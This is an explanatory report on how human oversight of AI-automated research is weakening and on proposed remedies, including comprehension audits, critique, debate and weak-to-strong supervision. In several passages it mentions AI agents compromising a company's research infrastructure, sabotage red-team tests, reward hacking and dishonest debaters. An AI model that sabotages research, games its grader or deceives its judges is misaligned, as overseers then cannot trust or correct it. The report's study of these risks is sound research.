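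In the monthly figures, excluding accounts that submit in bulk, reviewers wrote about twice as many comments in June 2026 as in an average month of early 2024, but on nearly five times as much code. (Both totals grew partly because the sample included more active projects by then.) The average reviewed pull request grew from about 370 lines to 640, while the comments on it fell from about 1.45 to 1.1. Comments per line therefore fell mainly because each review covered far more code, and to a lesser extent because reviewers commented less on each pull request.

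Bulk accounts received much less review. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 "fleet operators", accounts that had at least 300 pull requests accepted in a single quarter. People reviewed roughly half of such accounts' work in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026, by which time these accounts produced about 15% of all accepted pull requests. Some of that decline comes from projects that joined the sample later; in the 332 repositories active throughout, people still reviewed 44%. The researchers defined these accounts by volume alone, so some of their work may not have been AI-generated.

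Comments per line also fell within the same 332 repositories, so the fall does not depend on newer projects. The June 2026 rate was 52% of the early 2024 rate for work without traces of AI, and 36% for work with them. The fall is harder to interpret. Reviewers may have less to say about cleaner code, or may leave small remarks to bots. The line counts also include automatically generated files, which people don't normally read closely. The comparison between work with and without AI is also weak, because many coding tools leave no trace and much of the "non-AI" work probably involved them.

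The researchers also did not measure defects, though they cite earlier work in which participation in code review predicted fewer defects after release. Their data are good evidence that human commentary has not kept up with the volume of code, but weaker evidence that reviewers are missing more. It is uncertain whether the same has happened inside AI companies, which can require review in a way that volunteers can't, but also have more agents and stronger reasons to hurry.

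### Whether logs make AI work easier to inspect

One objection is that AI work is easier to inspect than this argument assumes. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems produce extensive logs, written reasoning and records of their internal activity, which make their work more transparent than equivalent human work. A human researcher may abandon an idea without ever writing down why. With an agent's records, a company can search everything the agent did, pick sessions at random and review any step.

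This advantage is greatest when someone already knows what to look for. If a researcher discovers that a grader has been accepting programs that cheat, the logs can help identify every experiment that used that grader. After a comparable human mistake, an investigator would depend on people's notes and memories.

Noticing the problem is harder, because somebody has to read the logs. Anthropic's staff read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts that its monitoring flags. In the invented example, if logs let reviewers work twice as fast, they could read 2,000 of the 8,000 changes, and 132 defects would still escape. Reviewers would have to work eight times as fast to read all the changes.

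Logs can also be misleading. Chan and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning may be an after-the-fact rationalisation, and records of internal activity are long lists of numbers that people cannot interpret without special tools. OpenAI cautions that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. Logs therefore make investigation much easier, but they improve everyday review mainly if software does most of the reading, which requires people to trust the software.

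### What companies could measure

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for tracking automated research, ten of which bear on oversight. The other four help show how much AI is doing or how fast it is improving: AI scores on research tasks, gains in computing efficiency, how a company divides its computing power among activities, and the share of research spending that goes to computing.

| Metric | What it can reveal about oversight | What it can miss |
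|---|---|---|
| Trials of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Whether human supervision still improves the work | Real projects, which are messier than test tasks |
| Red-team tests, in which an AI tries to sabotage research in a closed environment | How often existing checks detect sabotage | Whether an AI would attempt it unprompted |
| Misalignment evaluations | How inclined a model is to cheat or deceive | Bad behaviour by models that recognise a test |
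| Staff surveys on AI use | How much AI helps with review | Errors in people's judgement of their own productivity |
| Surveys on AI's part in high-stakes decisions | How much depends on AI advice, and who checked it | Involvement that staff play down, and bad decisions |
| Time tracking | Hours spent on review | How carefully people read |
| Retrospectives on defects | How many defects got past each level of review | Defects that nobody has found |
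| Counts of AI subversion incidents | How often AI systems undermine real research | Attempts that succeed in staying hidden |
| Number and performance of researchers | How many people could carry out review | Staffing changes that have nothing to do with AI |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | Which important actions escape human review | Easy exceptions and approvals given without thought |

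The retrospectives come closest to measuring the gap. For a random sample of AI-generated work, the company would record what kind of human review each item received, how much AI helped with that review, and when any defect came to light. If defects become more common while the level of review stays constant, the need for review has risen. Defects in code are fairly clear, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a research analysis is wrong, and an error may emerge only long afterwards. Chan and colleagues expect this metric to take more effort than any other, and they suggest starting with time tracking, permission lists and surveys about high-stakes decisions.

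Any of these numbers can mislead on its own. A falling defect count could mean that the agents have improved or that people have stopped looking for defects, and tracking the time people spend on review would help to tell which. If AI played a growing part in high-stakes decisions while defects in its work became more common, that would be much stronger grounds for concern than either trend alone.

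Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already publish some of this, including results of misalignment evaluations. Anthropic also often surveys its staff, though the quality of these surveys varies. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and conducted 53 interviews. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that by February 2026 Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its autonomy tests, and that the company based its judgement about the risks of automated research mainly on a survey of 16 people. That survey helped Anthropic judge whether the model could replace junior researchers, not whether staff could review its work.

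OpenAI has disclosed a serious incident in which agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026. A single disclosure doesn't show whether such incidents are becoming more frequent.

Both companies also report how often people step in while an agent is working. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. At Anthropic, staff correct or take over from Claude less often than they did a year ago. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate, as judged by another Claude, rose 50 percentage points in six months to reach 76% in May 2026. Fewer interventions may well mean that the agents make fewer mistakes, but a supervisor who has stopped paying attention also intervenes less. Bodkin and colleagues add that a person can correct an agent repeatedly because its results look wrong, without ever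 understanding the code.

Some of the most informative metrics are also the most sensitive. Defect records could embarrass a company, and details of how it makes decisions could help its competitors. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could give some of the data to auditors or government officials in confidence. METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 worked partly this way. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the published report, and METR could disclose the removal and say whether its findings depended on the removed information.

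Chan and colleagues also warn that many of their metrics lag behind events, so there may be less opportunity to act by the time they show a problem. A company could partly make up for this by setting limits in advance at which it would slow down. Bodkin and colleagues found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had proposed such limits for the figures they publish, and that none of those figures measures whether staff understand the work they approve.

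## How overseers lose understanding and how it can be tested

People who stop doing a job gradually lose the ability to check it. Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the parts of a job a machine can do and leave a person to monitor it and take over when it fails. But that person no longer practises the skills needed to take over, and failures tend to come in unusual conditions that demand more skill than the routine work did. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies her argument to AI agents.

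Bainbridge also saw that the first generation of operators can hide the problem. They learned by doing the work by hand, so a plant may run well on their knowledge for years, until they are replaced by people who never did it that way. AI companies probably still rely on that first generation, because most of their senior researchers learned to write training code before agents could do it.

Overseers lose understanding in stages. Suppose a researcher used to write the automated graders that select programs for a model's training data, and now asks an agent to write them. The researcher first loses practice, because they no longer keep running into ways a program can pass a test without solving the problem, as people who write graders do.

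Next, the researcher's mental model goes out of date. A mental model is a person's picture of how a system works and what its normal results look like, and people notice an error when something conflicts with that picture. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that fluent output leads people to stop checking once an answer sounds right, when they should first try to prove it wrong.

Finally, the researcher loses the confidence to refuse. Rejecting a grader means delaying a project and explaining to colleagues what is wrong with the grader, while the agent can produce a plausible defence in seconds. A researcher who is only vaguely uneasy will often approve. This last stage has the least direct evidence, because experiments usually measure what people know or notice, and rarely measure whether they are confident enough to refuse.

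### What the experiments measured

The experiment closest to AI research is Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), which gave 52 developers tasks that used Trio, an unfamiliar Python library. Half used an AI assistant and the rest coded by hand. Everyone then took a quiz focused on debugging, reading code and explaining concepts, which the researchers considered the most important skills for overseeing AI-written code.

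Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50% and the hand-coding group 67%, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a random member of the hand-coding group would outscore a random member of the AI group about seven times in ten. The gap was widest on debugging. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

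How people used the assistant also seems to matter. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored above 65%, which is about as well as people who had no help. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked conceptual questions may have been more curious or capable to begin with.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke questions the popular reading that the study proves AI makes people slower and dumber. He is right to be cautious, because the developers were learning something new and the quiz could not show whether anyone had lost an old skill. An expert AI researcher has far more background knowledge, but still meets unfamiliar code whenever an agent builds a new component. The study gives good reason to think that people who delegate such code learn less about it.

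There is evidence from medicine that experts can lose a skill they already have. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of about a fifth.

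This was an observational study, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall. It also concerns rapid visual detection, which may decay faster than the ability to judge a research design. It is still the most worrying result for AI companies, because the doctors were experts and the study measured how often they spotted a problem when they worked alone.

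Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, asked 54 people to write essays while sensors recorded their brain activity. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third had no tools. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. The ChatGPT users also showed weaker connectivity between brain regions, which is roughly what one would expect of people doing less of the work and does not show lasting harm. The study illustrates how someone can put their name to a text and know very little about it. But the essays had no consequences for their writers, so the study is weak evidence of how well a researcher remembers an experiment on which a product depends.

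Feeling responsible may counteract some of this. *Automation Bias, Accountability, and Verification Behaviors* (Mosier et al., 1996) examines automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated aid indicates without looking for other evidence, in students and airline pilots performing simulated flight tasks. Participants who felt accountable for how they used the aids checked them more often and made fewer errors. The pilots were experts too, so the result may well carry over to researchers. But people who feel accountable may just be more careful in general, and writing a name next to each approval may not make that person feel accountable.

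### What researchers at AI companies report

People at AI companies have reported experiences that fit this account, although nobody has measured how common they are. One employee quoted by Anthropic had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and added, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

Bodkin and colleagues collected similar statements from OpenAI. Selsam, the researcher who barely looks at raw code, also wrote that his colleagues "are losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that staff have no real choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read what another produced. The same researcher recalled that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

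Selsam was arguing for a position in a personal statement on AI risk, and Anthropic chose which remarks to publish. But Selsam's mention of "the will" suggests that a researcher who could still read the code may no longer see a reason to, a possibility the experiments miss.

Colleagues may also know less about each other's work. One Anthropic employee missed the small favours people used to ask of one another, such as help getting a script to run, because each created "a little mutual awareness". Lin and colleagues argue that if people stop recording the reasons for their decisions and defer to AI output, their team loses the shared knowledge it would need to challenge that output.

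Others report learning more with AI. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) describes a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, in which about 37% described doing work that had been beyond their reach. Some learned new skills from the AI, and some had to put their unwritten knowledge into words to guide it. In Anthropic's 2025 staff survey, fixing errors and learning about the codebase were the most common uses of Claude. AI can help people understand code, and a company could encourage this use.

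Self-reports are weak evidence either way, though. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites work by Joyner and colleagues (2024) suggesting that people may not notice their own skills decaying. It also warns of a long delay, because developers who learned too little in 2025 would not normally take on senior design work until 2030 to 2035. By then, a company that waits for senior staff to report a problem could have few people left who can recognise it.

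### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues go further than Bainbridge. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because supervising agents wears down the attention and judgement the job requires. A supervisor who receives many approval requests, most of them harmless, gradually stops reading them. Experienced developers also take shortcuts by treating the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. The second shortcut is especially risky if a model has learned to pass tests without doing the task.

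Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired supervisor approves a confident, easily skimmed summary. The developer counts the approval as a success and uses it in training, so the next model learns to write more summaries of that kind. Supervisors then have even less reason to look closely. The loop arises whenever a developer rewards approval that no longer depends on careful checking, even if nobody intends it. They present the loop as a risk and have not measured it in a working system.

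Their argument is stronger for some kinds of oversight than for others. Much of their evidence comes from people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people whose job was to find the AI's mistakes. A reviewer who looks for faults all day practises that skill, while someone who clicks "approve" every few minutes gets very little practice. As agents become more reliable, more supervisors will probably do the latter.

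One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to assess, while an agent follows a long, fast-moving plan whose actions the user must authorise. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents improve. Their reply is reasonable, but it leaves open how much companies could achieve by organising the work better.

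Mitchell and colleagues make several such suggestions. Supervisors could write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, rotate between tasks, and regularly do the underlying work without AI. A company could also plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the supervisor catches. This would measure vigilance directly if the planted errors were as hard to spot as real ones. But the results could easily end up in performance reviews, and people who know they are being tested may learn to look for planted errors.

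### A minimum level of understanding

Someone who pays enough attention to catch a planted error may still be unable to work out what went wrong in an unfamiliar failure. Lin and colleagues therefore propose a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the minimum understanding of a task that a person must keep to oversee it meaningfully with AI assistance. It has three parts, and strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another. The table applies them to the researcher responsible for a grader.

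| Capacity | What the researcher must be able to do | A possible test without AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Find faults that a fluent explanation hides | Examine a grader with a planted bug and explain the bug |
| Reconstruction | Rebuild the reasoning behind the design under time pressure | Explain from memory why each check exists and what depends on it |
| Boundary awareness | Recognise when to stop and ask for help | Decide whether to proceed when some of the evidence is missing |

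Overseers can meet the threshold without being able to do the job by hand. A developer doesn't need to remember a programming language's syntax, but must be able to reason about the assumptions behind a program and the ways it can fail. Falling below the threshold also differs from automation bias, which concerns how people behave when they make a decision. Someone may check today's output diligently while losing the knowledge they would need in a crisis.

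Lin and colleagues argue that oversight collapses suddenly once understanding falls below a threshold. On ordinary days the AI makes up for what the person has forgotten, so the tests pass. When something unusual happens, the person cannot work out which assumption failed. Their paper contains no new experiment and gives no way to calculate the threshold for a particular job. The collapse may also look more sudden than it is, because a steady decline in knowledge would go equally unnoticed until the first serious failure. Either way, a company that had not tested people beforehand would learn of the problem only during a serious failure.

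*Position: AI as Part of Self* (2026) suggests a possible objection to tests without AI, because it treats a person and an AI system as one thinking system that researchers should assess as a whole. On that view, taking away the AI is like testing an accountant without a spreadsheet. This is a fair point for most work, but a test that lets the person rely on the AI cannot show whether they would notice its mistakes. Lin and colleagues accept that people will use tools, and want to know whether people can still reason when the help is missing, late or in dispute.

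If someone cannot meet the threshold, Lin and colleagues propose that the organisation redesign the work, narrow that person's role or give the responsibility to someone who can. Leaving a person formally in charge of something they don't understand mainly provides someone to blame.

### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues turn this idea into a comprehension audit, which resembles a thesis defence. Independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, and if those people turn out not to understand the work, the company cannot release systems that depend on it.

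The auditors examine a "contribution", which might be a new dataset, a completed experiment or a change to the training recipe. A contribution may consist of hundreds of agent runs, but whoever directed the work and accepted its results must answer for all of it. Auditors choose some contributions at random and others because they are important or novel, or because reviewers have commented unusually little on them. They then study the code, designs and results without telling the team. If they find good evidence of understanding, they may cancel the meeting and write a report explaining why. They cannot cancel it if the contribution was chosen at random.

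The team learns of the audit shortly before the meeting, which might last up to ninety minutes. Its members may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or compose answers. The auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way, how it can fail and how it changed during development. No one person has to know everything, but for each important aspect somebody present must be able to answer, and must disclose anything they learned only after the team approved the work. If an expert has left the company, the people extending their work get a limited period to rebuild the missing knowledge, such as two months for an important system.

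The required depth depends on the subject:

| Depth | What it covers | Example question about a grader |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, the behaviour of the code, and the research process | What happens to a program that runs out of time? |
| Familiarity | Main findings and analysis of results | How did the team establish that the new data helped? |
| Limited | The model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour | Why did the model become more persuasive? |

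The team can pass without answering the last question. Bodkin and colleagues make this exception because nobody in the industry can fully explain why models behave as they do. Nuclear plant operators, by contrast, are examined on machines whose principles engineers understand well. The exception is fair to the researchers, but it lets a team pass without being able to explain the most worrying change in its model.

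A team passes, passes conditionally or fails. It passes conditionally if its gaps are in less critical areas or were left by a departing colleague, and it gets a deadline for closing them. It fails if it has even one critical gap. Honest mistakes of scientific judgement don't count against the team if the people involved understand what they did.

Two fictional cases, drafted by Claude Fable and edited by the researchers, illustrate the difference between passing and failing. In one, a team has built software that runs many training experiments and automatically promotes the best model. When asked about experiments that end early, the team leader says the software leaves them out of the ranking. In fact, the code replaces their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished model could be promoted. Nobody present knows whether that has happened, and the team fails,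 even though it described the overall design well and colleagues had reviewed every change.

In the other case, an engineer saw a strange six-point swing in a test result, repeated the test and reported the second score. The engineer can list the likely causes and explain the decision, but admits under questioning that there was no good reason to exclude the first run. The team passes, with a recommendation to be more rigorous, because the grade measures understanding. A bad analysis can do as much damage as a misunderstood one, but people have less reason to hide their mistakes if admitting one doesn't fail them.

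After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including releases for internal use. An executive takes responsibility for the remedy, and the restrictions end once the auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap. If the same part of the company fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases.

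The team can ask for corrections to the draft report and then appeal to a review board. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, because a second examination would reward the team for studying in the meantime. Restrictions stay in force during the appeal, and a team that doesn't attend a meeting within the time limit faces the same restrictions as one that failed. Individuals are not supposed to be penalized, but this may be hard to ensure because everyone will know whose answers held up the release.

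### How many audits are enough

Auditors can examine only a small sample of a company's research, so they need to know how large it must be to reveal a widespread loss of understanding. Suppose that a fraction *f* of all contributions would fail an audit, and that auditors choose *n* of them at random. Each one passes with probability 1 − *f*. If the results are independent, all of them pass with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, and the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For this chance to be at least *P*, the auditors need:

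(1 − *f*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *P*

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *f*) ≤ ln(1 − *P*). Because ln(1 − *f*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *P*) / ln(1 − *f*)

If 25% of contributions would fail and the auditors want a 99% chance of finding at least one, *n* must be at least ln(0.01) / ln(0.75), which is just over 16, so they need 17 audits. Bodkin and colleagues suggest this as a modest number of audits per quarter. The table gives their figures for failure rates of 5% and above, and the 1% row uses the same formula.

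| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits are good at revealing a serious general decline but little else. If 5% of contributions would fail, the auditors have a 58% chance of finding at least one failure. If all 17 teams pass, the auditors can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 16%. And if a company produces 1,000 contributions in a quarter, one of which could make the successor dangerous, a random sample of 17 has a less than 2% chance of including it. Auditors therefore also need to choose some contributions for their importance, although they cannot use those results to estimate how well people understand the company's work as a whole.

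The formula is also accurate only if an audit always exposes a lack of understanding. If auditors detect only 60% of the teams that should fail, they will observe a failure rate of about 15% when the true rate is 25%, and they will need 29 audits for the same 99% chance. They would also learn less than the formula implies from auditing several contributions by the same team, because its members would probably have the same gaps in understanding each time.

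### Cost, rehearsed answers and the missing trial

The audits themselves would use few of a large AI company's resources. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would occupy two outside auditors for three months, taking about 1,000 hours of their time and 150 hours of the company's. That is roughly 45 auditor hours and seven company hours per audit. These figures exclude the company's work to onboard the auditors and set up their access.

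Gaining the understanding being tested would take more time than the testing itself. Suppose 500 researchers each spent three more hours a week studying their agents' work so that they could pass. Over a quarter, this would total 19,500 hours, or 130 times the staff time the pilot requires. A delayed release could cost the company far more. The scheme is meant to impose these burdens, since a company that needed no extra time to understand its work would have little use for the audits. But they also explain why a company might prefer to weaken the standard.

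Teams could also prepare answers. Short notice and follow-up questions like those that caught the fictional team leader make this harder, and auditors can look for records made when the team approved the work. Still, a capable researcher might learn a good deal about one component in two days, and an agent could help by listing likely questions. The company would then have people who understand that component. But the purpose of the sample is to estimate how well people understand the hundreds of other components, and auditors could not infer that from answers crammed for the audit.

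No frontier AI company has tried comprehension audits. In the proposed pilot, auditors would grade separately, and Bodkin and colleagues would want them to agree at least 90% of the time. Agreement would show that the grading is consistent, but both auditors could still be wrong. If the pilot found no gaps in understanding, either the staff understood their work or the examination was too easy, and Bodkin and colleagues accept that the pilot could not show which.

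A company could check the audits by including some people who ought to fail. It might give a few researchers two days to prepare a component they had never worked on, then have them assessed by auditors who didn't know this. If most of them passed, other researchers' passes would be very little evidence of understanding. The company would also need to find out whether contributions that pass the audit turn out to have fewer serious defects. Without such evidence, it could reasonably run the pilot but would have a weak case for making releases depend on the grades.

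### The comparison with machine code

A more basic objection is that code written by agents might be the next step in programming, with plain English taking the place of languages such as Python or C. Programmers gave up reading machine code, the instructions that a processor carries out, decades ago. They write in a programming language, other software translates it, and hardly anyone inspects the result. Chan and colleagues note that such languages let people write more complex programs that still behave roughly as intended.

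The objection is right that understanding a system doesn't require reading every line. People have to ignore most of the detail to think about a large system, and a researcher who insisted on reading everything would probably understand less of what matters.

But a compiler translates a program into machine code, and the rules of the programming language determine what the translated program must do. There is therefore a definite answer to whether the compiler made a mistake. A request to "build a grader for long programming tasks" leaves hundreds of decisions to the agent. Many people also use the same compiler, so an error that one of them finds can be fixed for everyone, while an agent's mistake may be in a program that nobody else will ever run. Chan and colleagues point out that even compiler bugs, though rare, can cause subtle problems.

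Programmers who write in C also still decide how the program will solve the problem, and they can explain those decisions without seeing any machine code. A researcher who accepts a finished grader from an agent may have made none of the important decisions. The comparison works better where people can state exactly what a program must do and a computer can prove that it does so. Nobody yet knows how to state this exactly for a grader that is supposed to reward honest solutions.

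## Using AI systems to check AI systems and their successors

If people cannot read everything that agents produce, other AI systems can do part of the checking, as in Anthropic's automated code review. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. Bodkin and colleagues trace the term to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, who asked how to train AI systems well with limited human oversight. For example, someone who inspected an office for hours could tell whether a cleaning robot had done a good job, but nobody can do that for every training attempt. The developer therefore rewards something easier to check, such as the absence of visible dirt, and the robot may learn to hide the mess under a rug.

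Some supervisors could judge an AI system's work but lack the time. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) studied a harder problem, which is how to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. They gave people difficult tasks and an unreliable AI assistant to chat with. With the assistant, people did substantially better than it did alone, and better than they did without help. The result is encouraging, but the researchers knew the right answers, and the supervisor of a successor model often won't.

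### Critique and debate

In critique, one model looks for flaws in another's work and a person decides whether each reported flaw is real. A critic might report that a grader gives full marks to any program that exits before the tests begin. A researcher can check this without understanding the whole grader by writing such a program and seeing what mark it gets. They still have to judge how serious the flaw is, and they can't learn from the critique what the critic missed.

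Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, cite earlier studies in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics also invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise, so better models do not automatically make this kind of oversight easier. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), comments from a weak model still improved a stronger model's answers on reasoning and alignment benchmarks, though the gains depended heavily on the quality of the comments.

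Critics can be wrong, so it helps if somebody answers them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two models each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Only one model can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Suppose a traveller is deciding where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The traveller has to judge only the point on which the argument ends, rather than compare everything about the two places.

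The method can in principle settle questions far too large for the judge to check directly. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and Bob thinks she is wrong. She must also say how many there are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob picks that half. They repeat this on the chosen half, and after about 30 steps they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

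In mathematical terms, let *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) equal 1 if the judge accepts Alice's claim *x* about question *q* after hearing Bob's reply *y*. Alice can win a short debate if:

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

In a debate, the first debater can force a win if there exists a claim she can make that survives for every possible reply. Each further exchange adds another "there exists" and another "for every" to this condition. Irving and colleagues show that if both sides play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it needs enormous time. Without a debate, the same judge could check single answers and settle only questions in NP, whose solutions are quick to check.

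The proof assumes a judge who never makes a mistake about the last step, and Irving and colleagues call it an analogy. With human judges, debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may not always be true. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest debater makes a long argument that contains an error. The honest debater can only guess where the error is, so they cannot direct the judge to it.

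Experiments with people give debate modest support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. After reading a debate, people chose the correct one of two statements 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3% before (p = 0.028). The improvement is large, but random guessing would be right 50% of the time. In a separate test on related questions, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Groups of judges with weighted votes did best, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%.

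Carro and colleagues also tested consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and replies to the judge's questions. People's accuracy did not improve (51% before and 49% after). *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people normally use AI in much the same way, with one model giving an answer and a person deciding whether to accept it. A researcher who questions an agent about its own experiment is in the same position. The test was harsher than ordinary work because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, but the result is still a good reason to have a second model argue against the first.

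A company short of reviewers might prefer an AI judge, but the evidence for AI judges is mixed. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall may be chance. Elasky and colleagues offer a possible explanation. In their tests on programming and logic problems, debate helped in three of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. These judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often with debate. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, so a company may not need to pay for long debates. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a company could test for both conditions before relying on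 an AI judge.

Developers can also use debate to train a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker, unchanging model as the judge. They chose this setup because a company might well use its previous model to judge the next one. "Alice" solved a problem, "Bob" criticised the solution, and the judge voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

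Without Bob, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell even as its reward rose. With Bob, accuracy peaked slightly higher (74.7% against 72.6%) and stayed near its peak for many more training steps. The stability matters more than the higher peak, because a company that didn't know the right answers could not tell when to stop training. But without a length limit, Bob won almost every time by writing long criticisms, which the judge favoured. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting him to at most 150 words, but this also gives an honest critic less room to explain a subtle error.

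In this kind of training, people choose the problems, the judge and the rules, and then decide whether to trust the result, but they do not judge individual solutions.

### Training a strong model under a weak supervisor

Another approach is to accept that the supervisor will make mistakes and hope that the stronger model learns what the supervisor meant. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small model as the supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They trained a larger model on those labels. They also trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers to find out how well it could have done with a perfect supervisor.

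The performance gap recovered, or PGR, measures how much of the larger model's advantage survives the poor supervision. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the formula:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 81% and the perfectly supervised copy 90%, the PGR is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.7. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as the perfectly supervised copy despite the bad labels.

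In real use, a person would replace the small model. A researcher might label programs as honest or cheating, get some wrong, and rely on the model to learn the intended distinction, which it may already represent better than the researcher does. But the model could instead learn to predict the researcher's labels, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues reduced this problem by rewarding the student model for confidence in its own predictions, which improved results on most of their language tasks. This also makes it easier for a model to overrule its supervisor, including when the supervisor is right.

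The method also works less well when the supervisor is much weaker than the student. With image-recognition models, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the PGR fell steadily as the gap between the two widened. Calculating the PGR also requires the score of a perfectly supervised model, so researchers can do it only where somebody already knows the right answers.

Most of these methods remain research projects. Companies use AI graders and reviewers on a large scale, but in October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a frontier company using the more elaborate protocols in production.

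### Agents that researched weak supervision

In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents looked for better ways to use a weak model to supervise a strong one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 their own workspaces, a shared forum and a server that scored their ideas. The weak model had about half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the strong one had four billion. The two models' task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

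Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best result recovered 23% of the gap (a PGR of 0.23). The agents recovered 97% in five days. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

The agents' success depended on scoring that people had designed. The researchers chose a problem with a single numerical measure of progress, selected the models and data, removed the shortcuts they could foresee and kept the correct labels on a separate server. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls the problem unusually well suited to automation for this reason. The researchers also influenced the agents' ideas by giving each agent a different, vague starting point. Without them, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and recovered much less of the gap, though still almost three times as much as the researchers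 had.

The comparison with the researchers is not entirely fair. They tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited answers for scoring, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge effectively turned the test data into practice data. A better test is whether the ideas worked elsewhere. With some adjustment of its settings, the best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. Another leading method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made programming results worse.

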